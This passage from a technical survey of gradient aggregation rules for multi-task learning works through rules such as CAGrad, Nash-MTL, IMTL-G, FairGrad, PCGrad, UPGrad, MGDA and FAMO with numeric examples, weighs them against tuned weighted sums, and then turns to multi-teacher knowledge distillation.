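The constant c sets the radius of the search as a fraction of the average's length. At c = 0 the rule returns the average, and as c grows without limit its direction approaches MGDA's. The dual problem again has one weight per objective. Writing g_w for the weighted average Σₘ wₘgₘ, the steps are:

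1. Choose non-negative weights that add up to 1 and minimise ⟨g_w, g₀⟩ + c|g₀||g_w|.
2. Move from g₀ by a distance of c|g₀| in the direction of g_w, so that d = g₀ + c|g₀| g_w / |g_w|.

In the example, g₀ is (9.5, 0.5), with length 9.51. For c = 0.5, all the weight goes to g₂, and d lies 4.76 from g₀ in the direction of g₂, at about (6.14, 3.86). Its inner products with g₁ and g₂ are 123 and −2.3, so L₂ still rises, but only a quarter as fast as under averaging.

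The conflict remains because a vector within a distance of c|g₀| from the average g₀ can make an angle of at most arcsin(c) with it, which is 30 degrees for c = 0.5. The average makes an angle of 132 degrees with g₂, so it must turn by at least 42 degrees to stop conflicting, and that requires c of about 0.67. Quinton and Rey show that for every c below 1, there is a pair of gradients for which the rule's result still conflicts with one of them.

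Because CAGrad keeps d within c|g₀| of g₀, the inner product of d and g₀ is at least (1 − c)|g₀|². With c below 1, a small enough step therefore always lowers the average loss, and Liu and colleagues prove convergence to a stationary point of that average. In the earlier example, where the losses are half the squared distances from (0, 0) and (4, 0), MGDA and PCGrad stop when they reach the segment between the two points. From (1, 0), CAGrad with c = 0.5 continues along the segment to (2, 0), where the average is lowest, at half the speed of plain averaging. L₁ rises on the way because the path leads away from (0, 0).

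CAGrad is therefore best understood as a modified way of minimising the average loss, and the chosen settings support this. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of c from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the one with the lowest average training loss. They chose 0.4 for the indoor photographs of NYUv2 and 0.2 for the Cityscapes street scenes, so the update could turn at most 24 and 12 degrees, respectively, from the average gradient.

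### Ignoring the lengths of the gradients

Nash-MTL borrows its rule from game theory. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* treats each task as a player whose payoff is the inner product of its gradient with d. If the players fail to agree, the parameters stay where they are and every payoff is zero. John Nash had shown that a few conditions on a fair agreement single out one solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

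maximise over d: log⟨g₁, d⟩ + … + log⟨g_M, d⟩, subject to |d| ≤ ε

The derivative of this sum is Σₘ gₘ/⟨gₘ, d⟩. At the best point on the boundary it must be parallel to d, so each gradient's weight is proportional to one over its own gain. Leaving aside the length of d, the rule is

d = Σₘ λₘgₘ, with λₘ⟨gₘ, d⟩ = 1 for every m

Quinton and Rey write that they could not verify the published proof of this formula, but the derivative argument is enough whenever a common descent direction exists.

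With two objectives, both conditions contain the term λ₁λ₂⟨g₁, g₂⟩, so subtracting one from the other gives λ₁|g₁| = λ₂|g₂|. The two weighted gradients are then equally long, and their sum bisects the angle between g₁ and g₂ whatever their original lengths. In the example, the weights are about 0.09 and 1.31, which gives d = (0.54, 1.31) and inner products of 10.8 and 0.77. L₁ therefore falls 14 times as fast as L₂. This factor is the ratio of the gradient lengths, whereas under PCGrad it is the ratio of the squared lengths.

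The lengths cancel because multiplying a loss by a constant k only adds log k to the sum, which doesn't change where the maximum lies. The paper calls this invariance the only one of Nash's conditions that is not natural for multi-task learning, and adopts it because a single direction could otherwise dominate. Because of this invariance, the rule overweights objectives that are almost finished, as does dividing each gradient by its length.

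The length of d is also a problem. Multiplying the conditions out gives |d|² = M, so the update is as long right next to a solution as it is far away. Hu and colleagues found that this made Nash-MTL unstable on the census task, where training overshot near stationary points. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 made training smooth.

IMTL-G, the gradient version of "impartial multi-task learning", starts from geometry. It looks for a d whose projection onto every gradient has the same length:

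⟨g₁, d⟩ / |g₁| = … = ⟨g_M, d⟩ / |g_M|, with weights that add up to 1

IMTL-G finds its weights by solving only a system of linear equations. For two objectives, its update is again along the bisector and equals Nash-MTL's update with rescaled weights. In the example, the weights are 0.07 and 0.93, d is (0.39, 0.93), and the inner products are 7.7 and 0.55. With more objectives, the two rules differ because IMTL-G allows negative weights and Nash-MTL does not.

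### One scale from the average to MGDA

Hu and colleagues showed in 2026 that most of these rules solve versions of one problem:

minimise over d: s(⟨g₁, d⟩, …, ⟨g_M, d⟩) + r(|d|)

The function s penalises small gains and r penalises long updates. Suppose r is half the squared length of the update. If s is minus the mean of the gains, the solution is the plain average of the gradients. If s is minus the smallest gain, the solution is the MGDA update. If s is minus the geometric mean of the gains, the solution has the same direction as the Nash-MTL update but can differ in length. CAGrad uses the same s as MGDA but replaces the penalty on length with the limit on the distance from g₀.

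The mean, the geometric mean and the minimum all belong to one family, the power means:

((x₁ᵖ + … + x_Mᵖ) / M)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the ordinary mean at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p falls to 0, and the smallest value as p goes to minus infinity. Lowering p makes the result depend more on the objective that gains least.

FairGrad, which Ban and Ji introduced in 2024, turns this choice into a parameter α, equal to 1 − p. Its weights satisfy

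λₘ = 1 / ⟨gₘ, d⟩^α

At α = 1 this is Nash-MTL's condition. At α = 2, an objective that gains half as much gets four times the weight. On the example pair this gives d = (0.19, 1.13), with inner products of 3.9 and 0.94. Other values of α divide the gains as follows:

| α | Equivalent rule | Fall in L₁ for each unit of fall in L₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | | 116 |
| 1 | Nash-MTL | 14.1 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean of the gains | 4.1 |
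| 5 | | 1.8 |
| Infinity | MGDA | 1 |

As α goes to 0, FairGrad's limit is the plain average only if the average conflicts with no gradient, because FairGrad only allows updates whose inner products with the gradients are all non-negative. Here the average does conflict with a gradient, so the limit is the direction of DualProj, (5, 5). Hu and colleagues list the average as the limit without this condition.

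Writing the rules in this form also yields a short convergence proof. Suppose that s is convex, decreases as the gains increase, and is zero when all the gains are zero. Choosing d = 0 gives the value 0, so at the solution −s must be at least ½|d|². Because s is convex, −s is also at most a weighted sum of the gains, with fixed weights given by the slope of s at zero. Let F be the sum of the losses with those weights. Then

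⟨∇F, d⟩ ≥ ½|d|²

This is the same kind of inequality used to derive MGDA's 1/√T rate, and it can hold even when d conflicts with some of the gradients. It applies to the plain average and capped MGDA as well as to Nash-MTL and MGDA.

The framework is less informative about the remaining rules. UPGrad and DualProj fit only if s contains weights already found by projection, so the formula just restates their result. IMTL-G corresponds to an s that penalises a gain above its target as much as one below it, which violates the condition that s decreases. PCGrad cannot be written in this form for three or more objectives.

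The table shows the results for the example pair. Because the updates differ greatly in length, the last column gives the inner products after scaling each d to length 1.

| Rule | d | Inner products with g₁ and g₂ | The same for length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (9.5, 0.5) | 190, −9 | 20.0, −0.95 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (6.14, 3.86) | 123, −2.3 | 16.9, −0.31 |
| PCGrad and UPGrad | (5, 5.5) | 100, 0.5 | 13.5, 0.07 |
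| Nash-MTL | (0.54, 1.31) | 10.8, 0.77 | 7.7, 0.54 |
| IMTL-G | (0.39, 0.93) | 7.7, 0.55 | 7.7, 0.54 |
| FairGrad, α = 2 | (0.19, 1.13) | 3.9, 0.94 | 3.4, 0.82 |
| MGDA | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.95, 0.95 |

Rules lower in the table improve L₂ more and L₁ less, and the gradients alone don't determine which trade-off to choose. PCGrad and UPGrad suit losses whose sizes are meaningful, because a larger loss keeps its larger influence on the update, while Nash-MTL and IMTL-G suit losses whose units are arbitrary.

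Results from the federated learning test with an attacker roughly follow this order. With weights rescaled to add up to 1, UPGrad reached 51.1% accuracy, Nash-MTL 43.3% and MGDA 21.1%. A single reversed gradient can hold a rule back more when the rule gives more protection to the objective that gains least.

These figures describe the vector d that each rule returns, but with momentum or an adaptive optimizer the parameters may not move along −d, as Khosrowshahli, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring the Potential of Multi-objective Optimization for Single-task Model Learning*. Adam's first step, for example, divides each entry of the update by its absolute value, leaving only the sign. Every d in the table has two positive entries, so Adam's first step would be in the direction −(1, 1) under all the rules. That step would lower L₁ and leave L₂ unchanged to first order. Later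 steps would differ, because Adam averages over past updates.

### Three or more objectives

With three gradients, PCGrad edits each one against the other two in turn, and the second edit can undo the first. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample:

g₁ = (1, √3, 0.1), g₂ = (−2, 0, 0.1), g₃ = (1, −√3, 0.1)

In their first two coordinates, the three gradients point 120 degrees apart, and every pair conflicts. Each also has a third component of 0.1, so d = (0, 0, 1) has an inner product of 0.1 with each gradient, and a step along −d lowers all three losses. PCGrad, applying its projections in numerical order, returns about (0, −0.28, 0.22). The inner products of this vector with the three gradients are −0.47, 0.02 and 0.51, so a step along its negative raises L₁.

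Reversing the order moves the harm from L₁ to L₃. Yu and colleagues draw the order at random for each gradient. This gives eight combinations here, and in six of them one loss rises. Averaged over all eight, the update is (0, 0, 0.22), which lowers every loss, so the errors should partly cancel over many steps. UPGrad doesn't depend on the order and always returns (0, 0, 0.30). Hu and colleagues also suggest repeating PCGrad's edits until each gradient conflicts with none of the others, but the result still depends on the order.

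PCGrad can also return a non-zero update at a Pareto stationary point, where it should stop. Quinton and Rey consider such a point with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.5, −1), where every non-zero update conflicts with at least one of the three. PCGrad never returns zero there, and its average update over the random orders raises the third loss.

IMTL-G can fail more badly. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples the gradients are, after rounding,

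g₁ = (8.66, −5, 0), g₂ = (−8.66, −5, 0), g₃ = (0, −0.995, 0.1)

The three gradients have lengths 10, 10 and 1. IMTL-G returns d = (0, 0.025, 0.125), whose inner products with them are −0.127, −0.127 and −0.013. A small step along −d therefore raises every loss, although a small step along d would lower them all. This happens because IMTL-G requires the weights to add up to 1. Solving the linear equations first gives a vector with equal positive projections onto the gradients, but its weights add up to about −79, so dividing by their sum reverses the direction. A program could prevent this by checking the sign of the sum. Quinton and Rey had observed that IMTL-G seems to be non-conflicting when the gradients are linearly independent, but this example is a counterexample because its gradients are independent.

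With more objectives, the rules also differ in how much weight they give a majority, which matters for an ensemble of similar teachers. Suppose that 24 objectives have the gradient (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). These gradients don't conflict, so UPGrad returns the plain average, which moves the first parameter 24 times as far as the second. Nash-MTL maximizes a sum of logarithms, 24 of which are equal, so its ratio is √24, or about 4.9. MGDA and IMTL-G move both parameters equally because repeated gradients don't change their result. A single teacher that differs from the rest therefore has very little influence under UPGrad, but as much as all the others combined under MGDA.

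### Backward passes and memory

In their basic form, all of these rules need one backward pass per objective at every step and keep M gradients in memory. A plain weighted sum needs one of each. For most networks this matters more than the calculation of the weights, but the calculation is not always negligible. Quinton and Rey timed one pass through their 1,024 street-number images, with 32 objectives per batch:

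| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the average loss | 0.79 |
| Separate gradients, then a plain average | 1.41 |
| IMTL-G | 1.48 |
| UPGrad | 1.80 |
| CAGrad | 1.93 |
| PCGrad | 2.78 |
| MGDA | 5.50 |
| Nash-MTL | 7.88 |

Computing the separate gradients took less than twice as long as ordinary training because a graphics card can compute the gradients of 32 images in parallel. Finding the weights took most of the time for MGDA and Nash-MTL, though Quinton and Rey caution that their code was still inefficient. UPGrad took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training, so it saves time only if it needs fewer than half as many steps. The overhead can be small with fewer objectives. Khosrowshahli and colleagues measured running times 2% to 64% longer than for weighted sums across tasks that included image generation and molecule design.

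Several shortcuts reduce the number of backward passes. Liu and colleagues compute separate gradients for a random subset of the tasks and treat the average gradient of the rest as one more objective. This ran twice as fast as PCGrad when the subset was 4 of 10 simulated robot tasks, and five times as fast when it was 8 of 50. The success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.82 with 10 tasks and from 0.52 to 0.50 with 50, both within the noise. *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* keeps the same weights for several steps, which made Nash-MTL up to ten times as fast on molecular properties but sometimes noticeably reduced performance.

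Memory allows a different saving. The weights depend only on inner products, and the inner product of two long gradients is the sum of the inner products of their pieces. Quinton and Rey therefore propose going backwards through the network one layer at a time:

1. Compute every objective's gradient for the parameters of the current layer.
2. Add the inner products between these pieces to an M × M matrix, then discard the pieces.
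3. After the last layer, compute the weights from the matrix.
4. Run one ordinary backward pass on the weighted sum of the losses.

This method gives exactly the same update but stores separate gradients for only one layer at a time. It was worked out for networks whose layers form a simple sequence, and an efficient version for arbitrary networks was still an open problem in 2024.

The saving is essential for language models, because even one full gradient may not fit on a single graphics card. Distributed training already splits the parameters into blocks called buckets and processes them one after another. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* applies MGDA, CAGrad or PCGrad to each bucket as soon as its gradients are ready. Each card handles one language, and the cards exchange their gradients for that bucket through a single reusable buffer, so the extra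 memory never exceeds the size of one bucket, however many languages there are.

Unlike the layer-by-layer method, this changes the update because each bucket gets its own weights. MGDA can then stop too early, as shown before, but CAGrad with c below 1 cannot, because it stops only where the gradient of the average loss is zero. The choice among the three rules made little difference in tests on four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. For every model, their average scores on the eight training languages were within 0.7 points of one another.

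FAMO (fast adaptive multitask optimization), published in 2023, avoids separate gradients altogether. It aims for the same percentage fall in every loss, which is what MGDA gives when applied to the logarithms of the losses. Each step runs as follows:

1. Turn a list of M stored numbers into positive weights zₘ that add up to 1, using a softmax.
2. Run one backward pass on Σₘ zₘ log Lₘ, treating the weights as constants, and update the parameters. (FAMO also rescales this update by a common factor.)
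3. Evaluate the losses again and record how far each log Lₘ fell.
4. Lower the stored numbers of the objectives that fell fastest and raise those of the slowest.

The last step estimates inner products from the change in the losses, as in the variant of MGDA that Zhang and colleagues analyse. Suppose the losses in the example are currently 10 and 1. The gradients of their logarithms are then the original pair, (2, 0) and (−1, 1), and equal weights leave L₂ unchanged to first order. FAMO shifts weight towards L₂. If the gradients stayed the same, the weights would approach MGDA's 0.4 and 0.6, apart from a small pull towards equal weights.

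Each FAMO step needs one backward pass, one extra forward pass and M stored numbers, so compute and memory hardly grow with the number of objectives. But the weights always lag behind the gradients, and a step can raise a loss before the weights adjust. FAMO also assumes that every loss can come close to zero, so in distillation it needs the entropy correction described earlier.

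## Does aggregation beat a tuned weighted sum?

An aggregation rule is worth the extra computation only if it produces a better network or avoids a search for good weights.

The first results on deep networks favored aggregation over a sum with uniform weights. In 2018 Sener and Koltun tested MGDA on MultiMNIST, whose images overlay two handwritten digits, with one task for each digit. Their method classified 97.26% of the left-hand digits correctly, compared with 96.46% for the uniform sum. On the three Cityscapes tasks its segmentation score was 66.63, compared with 54.59, and on CelebA it lowered the average error from 9.62% to 8.25%.

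A network that minimises a weighted sum of the objectives, with positive weights, is Pareto optimal however much the tasks compete. If another network were at least as good on every objective and better on one, its weighted sum would be lower, which is impossible because the first network's sum is already the minimum. "Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization" therefore goes too far in claiming that minimising a weighted sum is valid only if the tasks do not compete.

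A better argument for aggregation is that the right weights may change during training. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* reports the cosines between the gradients for eight languages during fine-tuning of two language models. With Llama-3-8B, the cosines varied widely and often fell below zero. With Qwen3-8B, they stayed mostly positive, apart from occasional sharp conflicts. Unlike fixed weights, an aggregation rule can respond to such changes at every step, but this matters only if it also produces a better final network.

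### The plain sum with better regularisation

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared a baseline that sums the losses with every weight equal to 1 against MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and two randomised methods, GradDrop and random loss weighting. GradDrop randomly masks gradient entries whose signs differ between objectives, and random loss weighting draws new weights at every step.

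All the methods had access to the same standard regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. The techniques included dropout (randomly switching off units during training), a penalty on large parameters, and early stopping (using the version of the network with the highest accuracy on held-out validation data). On CelebA, Kurin and colleagues tried three strengths of the parameter penalty for each method.

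No aggregation rule consistently beat the plain sum on MultiMNIST, CelebA, Cityscapes or the simulated robot tasks of Meta-World. On CelebA, the average error was 9.1% for the sum, 9.07% for PCGrad and 9.78% for MGDA. PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the sum per pass through the data. On 50 robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the sum and more than a week with PCGrad, MGDA or GradDrop.

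Earlier papers reported that PCGrad beat the sum on the robot tasks. That advantage was no longer significant once Kurin and colleagues stabilised training by using a larger store of past experience, penalising large parameters and normalising rewards differently.

These results don't prove that the methods are equally good. The CelebA comparison used three runs per method, so there could be a modest difference even though the confidence intervals overlap. On Cityscapes, Kurin and colleagues could choose a different saved network for each measure. No single network had to do well on both segmentation and depth, which hides the trade-off the rules are meant to manage.

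They suggest that the rules work partly as regularisers. Without regularisation, the plain sum overfitted on CelebA sooner than the rules did, but with early stopping it reached the same accuracy. Late in training, the gradient of the summed loss was largest under MGDA and IMTL, so these rules were furthest from minimising the sum. The plain sum and most of the rules quickly brought every training loss close to its minimum, so the difficulty on this dataset was generalising to new images rather than resolving conflict on the training set.

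### A sweep over the weights

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) also tuned the weights in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*. Their main experiments trained one network to translate English into both French and a second language (Chinese, German or Romanian). They set the weights through sampling. If 30% of the training examples are French, the French loss has a weight of 0.3 on average. Nine mixtures and six learning rates gave 54 models for each language pair. They chose a small network to make the languages compete and so favour the aggregation rules.

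For Chinese and German, the aggregation rules matched the trade-off curve of the weighted sums or fell short of it. In most runs, MGDA, PCGrad, IMTL and GradNorm (which balances gradient lengths) gave the two languages nearly constant weights. The rules therefore behaved much like fixed weights in these experiments, which weakens the case for them based on changing conflict.

Romanian had only 610,000 training examples, compared with 41 million for French. A weighted sum with a split of about 30% to 70% did best on new text in both languages. The rules produced nearly equal weights and did much worse. This is evidence against the idea that the rules are good regularisers, because regularisation mattered most for the small Romanian dataset.

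Xin and colleagues also trained 1,960 models on Cityscapes, 1,008 on CelebA and 720 on MultiMNIST, searching over learning rates and regularisation for every method. The aggregation rules did clearly worse than weighted sums on Cityscapes and no better on the other two. On Cityscapes the segmentation loss was about ten times as large as the depth loss, and most of the best weighted sums gave segmentation a weight below 0.2. Kurin and colleagues had found equal weights sufficient on this dataset, but they hadn't required one network to do both tasks well.

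### Tuning effort and step size

Published results for the same method on CelebA vary so much that they can't settle which method is best. Xin and colleagues collected average errors from several papers, including those that introduced GradDrop and IMTL:

| Source of the figures | Weighted sum (%) | MGDA (%) | PCGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sener and Koltun | 9.62 | 8.25 | |
| GradDrop paper | 8.71 | 10.82 | 8.72 |
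| PCGrad paper | | 8.95 | 8.69 |
| IMTL paper | 9.99 | 9.96 | 10.01 |
| Kurin and colleagues | 9.1 | 9.78 | 9.07 |
| Xin and colleagues, test images | 9.23 | 9.53 | 9.35 |
| Xin and colleagues, validation images | 8.73 | 9.24 | 8.89 |

MGDA's error ranges from 8.25% to 10.82%, which is far more than the 0.3-point gap between the best and worst methods on Xin and colleagues' test images. They suspect that the baselines were poorly tuned, and note that many published figures look like their own validation results. Validation error understates the error on new images if the same validation images were used to choose which version of the network to keep.

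The choice of learning rates can also make one method appear better than another. In the translation experiments, Xin and colleagues simulated a common tuning method that tries three learning rates, each ten times the last. They shifted the starting value and recorded the best result each time. The standard deviation of these results was six to seven times that of repeated runs with different random seeds. Error bars based on seeds alone therefore miss most of the uncertainty in such a comparison.

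Aggregation rules make this worse because their updates differ in length. In the earlier example with gradients (20, 0) and (−1, 1), MGDA's update is a tenth as long as the plain average, so a learning rate that suits one can be far too large or too small for the other. Adam cancels a constant difference in length, but not one that changes during training.

Khosrowshahli and colleagues (2026) trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, on photographs of faces. Its two objectives were the reconstruction error and a term that regularises the compressed form. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the real and reconstructed images (lower is better). MGDA with each gradient divided by its loss reduced FID from 79.0 to 46.6.

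Yet this update had the same direction as the weighted sum's throughout training, with a cosine of 1.0. Only the length differed, so a weighted sum with a suitable learning-rate schedule should do about as well. Khosrowshahli and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of normalisation from that of step size. Plain MGDA, which did change the update's direction, reached an FID of 296.

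### Trade-offs that no weights can reach

With convex losses, every Pareto optimal point minimises some weighted sum, so no aggregation rule can reach a trade-off that a weighted sum can't. Neural network losses are not convex, and *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) shows that some trade-offs can't be reached with any choice of weights, even in a very simple network.

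Their network is linear. A shared layer turns each input into q numbers, and each of k tasks predicts its target with a weighted sum of those numbers. Let yᵢ be the list of the best linear predictions for task i on the training data. If each task uses the best weights for its own prediction, its squared error is

Lᵢ = constant + |yᵢ|² − |P yᵢ|²

Here P projects onto the space spanned by the shared features, which has at most q dimensions. Training the shared layer chooses this space, and each task gains the squared length of the part of yᵢ inside it.

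If q is at least k, the space can contain all the yᵢ. All the losses can then reach their minimums together, so the Pareto front is a single point, and any positive weights lead to it. Hu, Xian and colleagues note that this also holds for non-linear networks that are wide enough. But the result applies only to the training losses, and the tasks may still conflict on new data.

If q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for space. With q = 1 the space is a line in some direction s of length 1, and task i gains ⟨yᵢ, s⟩². Suppose there are three tasks, each yᵢ has length 1, and each pair has an inner product of −0.25. Four of the possible lines give these gains:

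| Line | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring task 1 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Favouring task 2 | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Favouring task 3 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Balanced | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The balanced line is Pareto optimal, but no choice of weights selects it. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced line has a weighted gain of 0.36. The weighted gains of the other three lines average 0.42, because each task gains 0.42 on average over those lines. At least one of the three therefore beats the balanced line.

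This happens because ⟨yᵢ, s⟩² is the same whether the inner product is positive or negative. Each pattern of signs gives its own curved surface of possible gains, and the balanced line lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet. For q = 1, Hu, Xian and colleagues prove that the whole Pareto front lies on one surface exactly when flipping the signs of some yᵢ can make every inner product between pairs of them nonnegative. This is impossible in the example, because flipping one vector changes two of the three signs, so the number of negative inner products stays odd.

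With two tasks, flipping the sign of one vector is always enough. The possible gains then trace an ellipse, and a weighted sum can reach every point on the Pareto front. Two-language comparisons like those of Xin and colleagues therefore could not have shown weighted sums missing points on the front in a linear network.

An aggregation rule can stop at the balanced line, because that line is Pareto stationary, but it may also end somewhere else. Hu, Xian and colleagues found on a real dataset that some rules reached balanced solutions that weighted sums missed. They also propose a remedy that keeps the weighted sums and chooses at random among several trained networks. In the example, choosing among the three unbalanced lines with equal probability gives every task an expected gain of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for the balanced line, but requires storing three networks.

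Distillation differs from this example because every teacher's loss is computed on the same student outputs. If the teachers disagree, even a very large student cannot match them all, so the Pareto front does not shrink to a point. But cross-entropy is convex in the student's logits, so if the student is flexible enough to produce any outputs, fixed weights can reach every Pareto optimal trade-off among the teachers. The theoretical case for aggregation is therefore stronger for a small student.

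### Fine-tuning language models in several languages

The best recent evidence for aggregation comes from the 2026 multilingual study. It fine-tuned four language models on 1,630 English examples and their translations into seven other languages, then tested reading comprehension, science, mathematics and general knowledge. The strongest baseline gave all eight languages equal weight and included every language in every step. Average scores for the eight languages were:

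| Model | Before fine-tuning | Equal weights | MGDA | CAGrad | PCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 45.3 | 46.8 | 46.2 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 46.1 | 47.2 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 68.1 | 69.3 | 69.5 | 69.2 |

The rules gained 0.8 to 1.8 points over equal weights, and 0.9 to 2.7 points on five languages absent from the fine-tuning data. In a separate translation test with four languages, the best rule for each model beat equal weights by 3.4 to 4.1 points into English and by 0.6 to 1.5 points from English.

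*Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* also varied how many parameters each rule handled at once, from a single block of the network to the whole model. In this test, all 72 averages on the two Qwen models beat equal weights by at least 0.8 points. The number of parameters handled at once seems to matter as little as the choice of rule.

However, the study did not tune the language weights, and it used one learning rate for each model family. Fine-tuning with equal weights made both Qwen models slightly worse. The learning rate may have been too high for them, and a lower one might have given equal weights some of the gains that the aggregation rules achieved. The results show that aggregation can beat sensible default weights, but not that it beats tuned ones.

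### Several objectives within one task

Khosrowshahli and colleagues tested whether aggregation helps when the objectives are parts of a single task. In one experiment, they trained networks to classify small photographs from a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. Ordinary training reached 38.96% accuracy. Treating each class as an objective, sampling the classes equally and using a plain weighted sum raised this to 42.46%. Replacing the sum with UPGrad raised it only to 42.88%, so balancing the classes accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. MGDA reached 29.18% or 31.78%, depending on its solver settings.

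UPGrad could help or hurt closely related models. On ImageNet, replacing a weighted sum with UPGrad worsened FID from 14.7 to 17.1 for an image-compression network with three objectives. With two more objectives, for edges and fine detail, UPGrad improved FID from 17.2 to 13.3. This was also better than the three-objective network with a weighted sum, so in this case the extra objectives helped only with UPGrad.

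The largest gain came from using AMTL (aligned multi-task learning) in reinforcement learning that modifies drug molecules to meet three criteria. AMTL makes the gradients perpendicular and equally long, where possible, before adding them. The share of molecules meeting all three criteria rose from 23.5% with a single combined reward to 54.1% with AMTL. But the combined reward did better on ease of synthesis (77.9% versus 72.6%), so different reward weights might have closed part of the gap. Khosrowshahli and colleagues did not search the weights exhaustively and do not claim to beat an optimally tuned sum.

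### When aggregation is worth trying

Aggregation has its clearest advantage when there is no compute to spare for tuning weights. For each translation pair, the full sweep by Xin and colleagues took 54 runs. MGDA needed only six, one for each learning rate, although each of its steps took about 2.4 times as long, so tuning it took as long as about 14 ordinary runs. The difference grows quickly with more objectives. With positive weights in steps of 0.05, there are 19 ways to divide the weight between two objectives and 50,388 ways to divide it among eight. A sweep that large is impractical, but even one more set of weights requires another full run. In the multilingual study, MGDA lengthened a 0.6-hour run on Llama-3-8B by only 0.2 hours.

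The saving disappears if the user wants a different trade-off from the one the rule finds. A sweep offers several trade-offs to choose from, whereas the one MGDA reaches depends on the starting point and the units of the losses.

Theory most favours aggregation when the network has limited capacity, but using the same computation to train a larger network may work better. In the translation experiments, computing separate gradients slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and did better on both languages. A larger network is not an option when the final network has to be small, as a distilled student usually does.

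Measured gradient conflict is a less reliable guide to how much aggregation helps than the theory suggests. Llama-3-8B showed much more conflict between languages than Qwen3-8B, but the three aggregation rules had about the same average gain over equal weights, 1.3 points for Llama and 1.2 for Qwen. Khosrowshahli and colleagues recommend starting with a tuned weighted sum and trying aggregation only if the weighted sum's update persistently conflicts with any objective's gradient and validation results are also unsatisfactory.

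## Distillation from several teachers since 2020

AE-KD weights the teachers using only their outputs and the student's. Later methods also use the correct labels, a network trained to choose the weights, or the gradient of a reference model. Several recent language models are trained with a single teacher for each prompt instead of a mix.

### Weights based on the correct labels

Zhang, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Confidence-Aware Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation*, argue that weights chosen without labels may mislead the student when some teachers predict badly. Their method, CA-MKD, sets the weights separately for each training image. If qₘ is the probability that teacher m gives the right class, then for M teachers

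λₘ = (1 − sₘ) / (M − 1), with sₘ = (1/qₘ) / (1/q₁ + … + 1/q_M)

In the earlier example, two teachers give the right class, "cat", a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.3. CA-MKD gives the teachers weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a student trained on these losses alone ends at 0.78 for "cat". It ends at 0.70 under AVER and, starting from 0.4, at 0.54 under AE-KD with C = 0.6. If the right class is "dog", the third teacher's weight rises to 0.47 and the student ends at 0.38 for "dog", compared with 0.30 under AVER and 0.46 under AE-KD. CA-MKD therefore improves on averaging in both cases, but by less than AE-KD when the third teacher is right.

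The adjustment is weak in large ensembles. Since the sₘ add up to 1, no weight exceeds 1/(M − 1), and the formula can give at most one teacher a weight of zero. If five of 25 teachers are badly and equally wrong, each of the five still gets a weight of at least 0.033, compared with 0.040 under AVER. Most of the experiments used three teachers.

Another way to judge a teacher is by its confidence, which needs no labels. EBKD, a 2020 method, gives more weight to teachers whose output has low entropy, meaning that most of the probability is on a few classes. The danger is that a teacher can be confidently wrong. *Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation via Teacher-Informed Mixture Priors* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy weights in a Bayesian method. In a simulation with two teachers that specialised in different regions of the data, the student trained with this method was 83% accurate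 with entropy weights and 79% with equal weights. In ordinary distillation, both weightings gave 72%.

### Learned weights

In 2023 the researchers behind CA-MKD replaced its formula with a trained network. Zhang, Chen and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation with Meta-Learning*, point out that a more accurate ensemble can produce a worse student, because a small student may be unable to absorb what the ensemble knows. Their method, MMKD, trains the weights for their effect on the student:

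1. A small network takes the logits of the student and all the teachers and returns one weight per teacher. A second network sets the weights for imitating the teachers' features.
2. The student trains on the weighted losses and the label loss.
3. Every five batches, a copy of the student takes a few training steps on a stored set of difficult images, using the current weights.
4. The method measures the copy's label loss on those images, differentiates it back through the training steps, and adjusts the two weighting networks to lower it.

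This targets label accuracy directly, which AE-KD does not, but steps 3 and 4 add computation.

*Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation with Reinforcement Learning for Visual Recognition* trains one small network, called an agent, per teacher. For each image, the agent receives the teacher's features, logits and label loss, along with two measures of the gap between student and teacher. It returns the teacher's weights for the output and feature losses. The reward after training the student is

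Rₘ = −(student's label loss) − α × (distance between outputs) − β × (distance between features)

where both distances are between the student and teacher m. The paper reports better results than earlier multi-teacher methods on image classification, object detection and segmentation.

The reward is a limited measure of teacher quality. On a given image, the student's label loss is the same for every teacher, so which teacher earns the highest reward depends only on how closely the student matches each one. This match also determines AE-KD's weights. Teacher quality can still affect the agent-based method's weights through the agent's inputs and through a confidence-based rule that the method combines with the agent's output.

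### AE-KD in later comparisons

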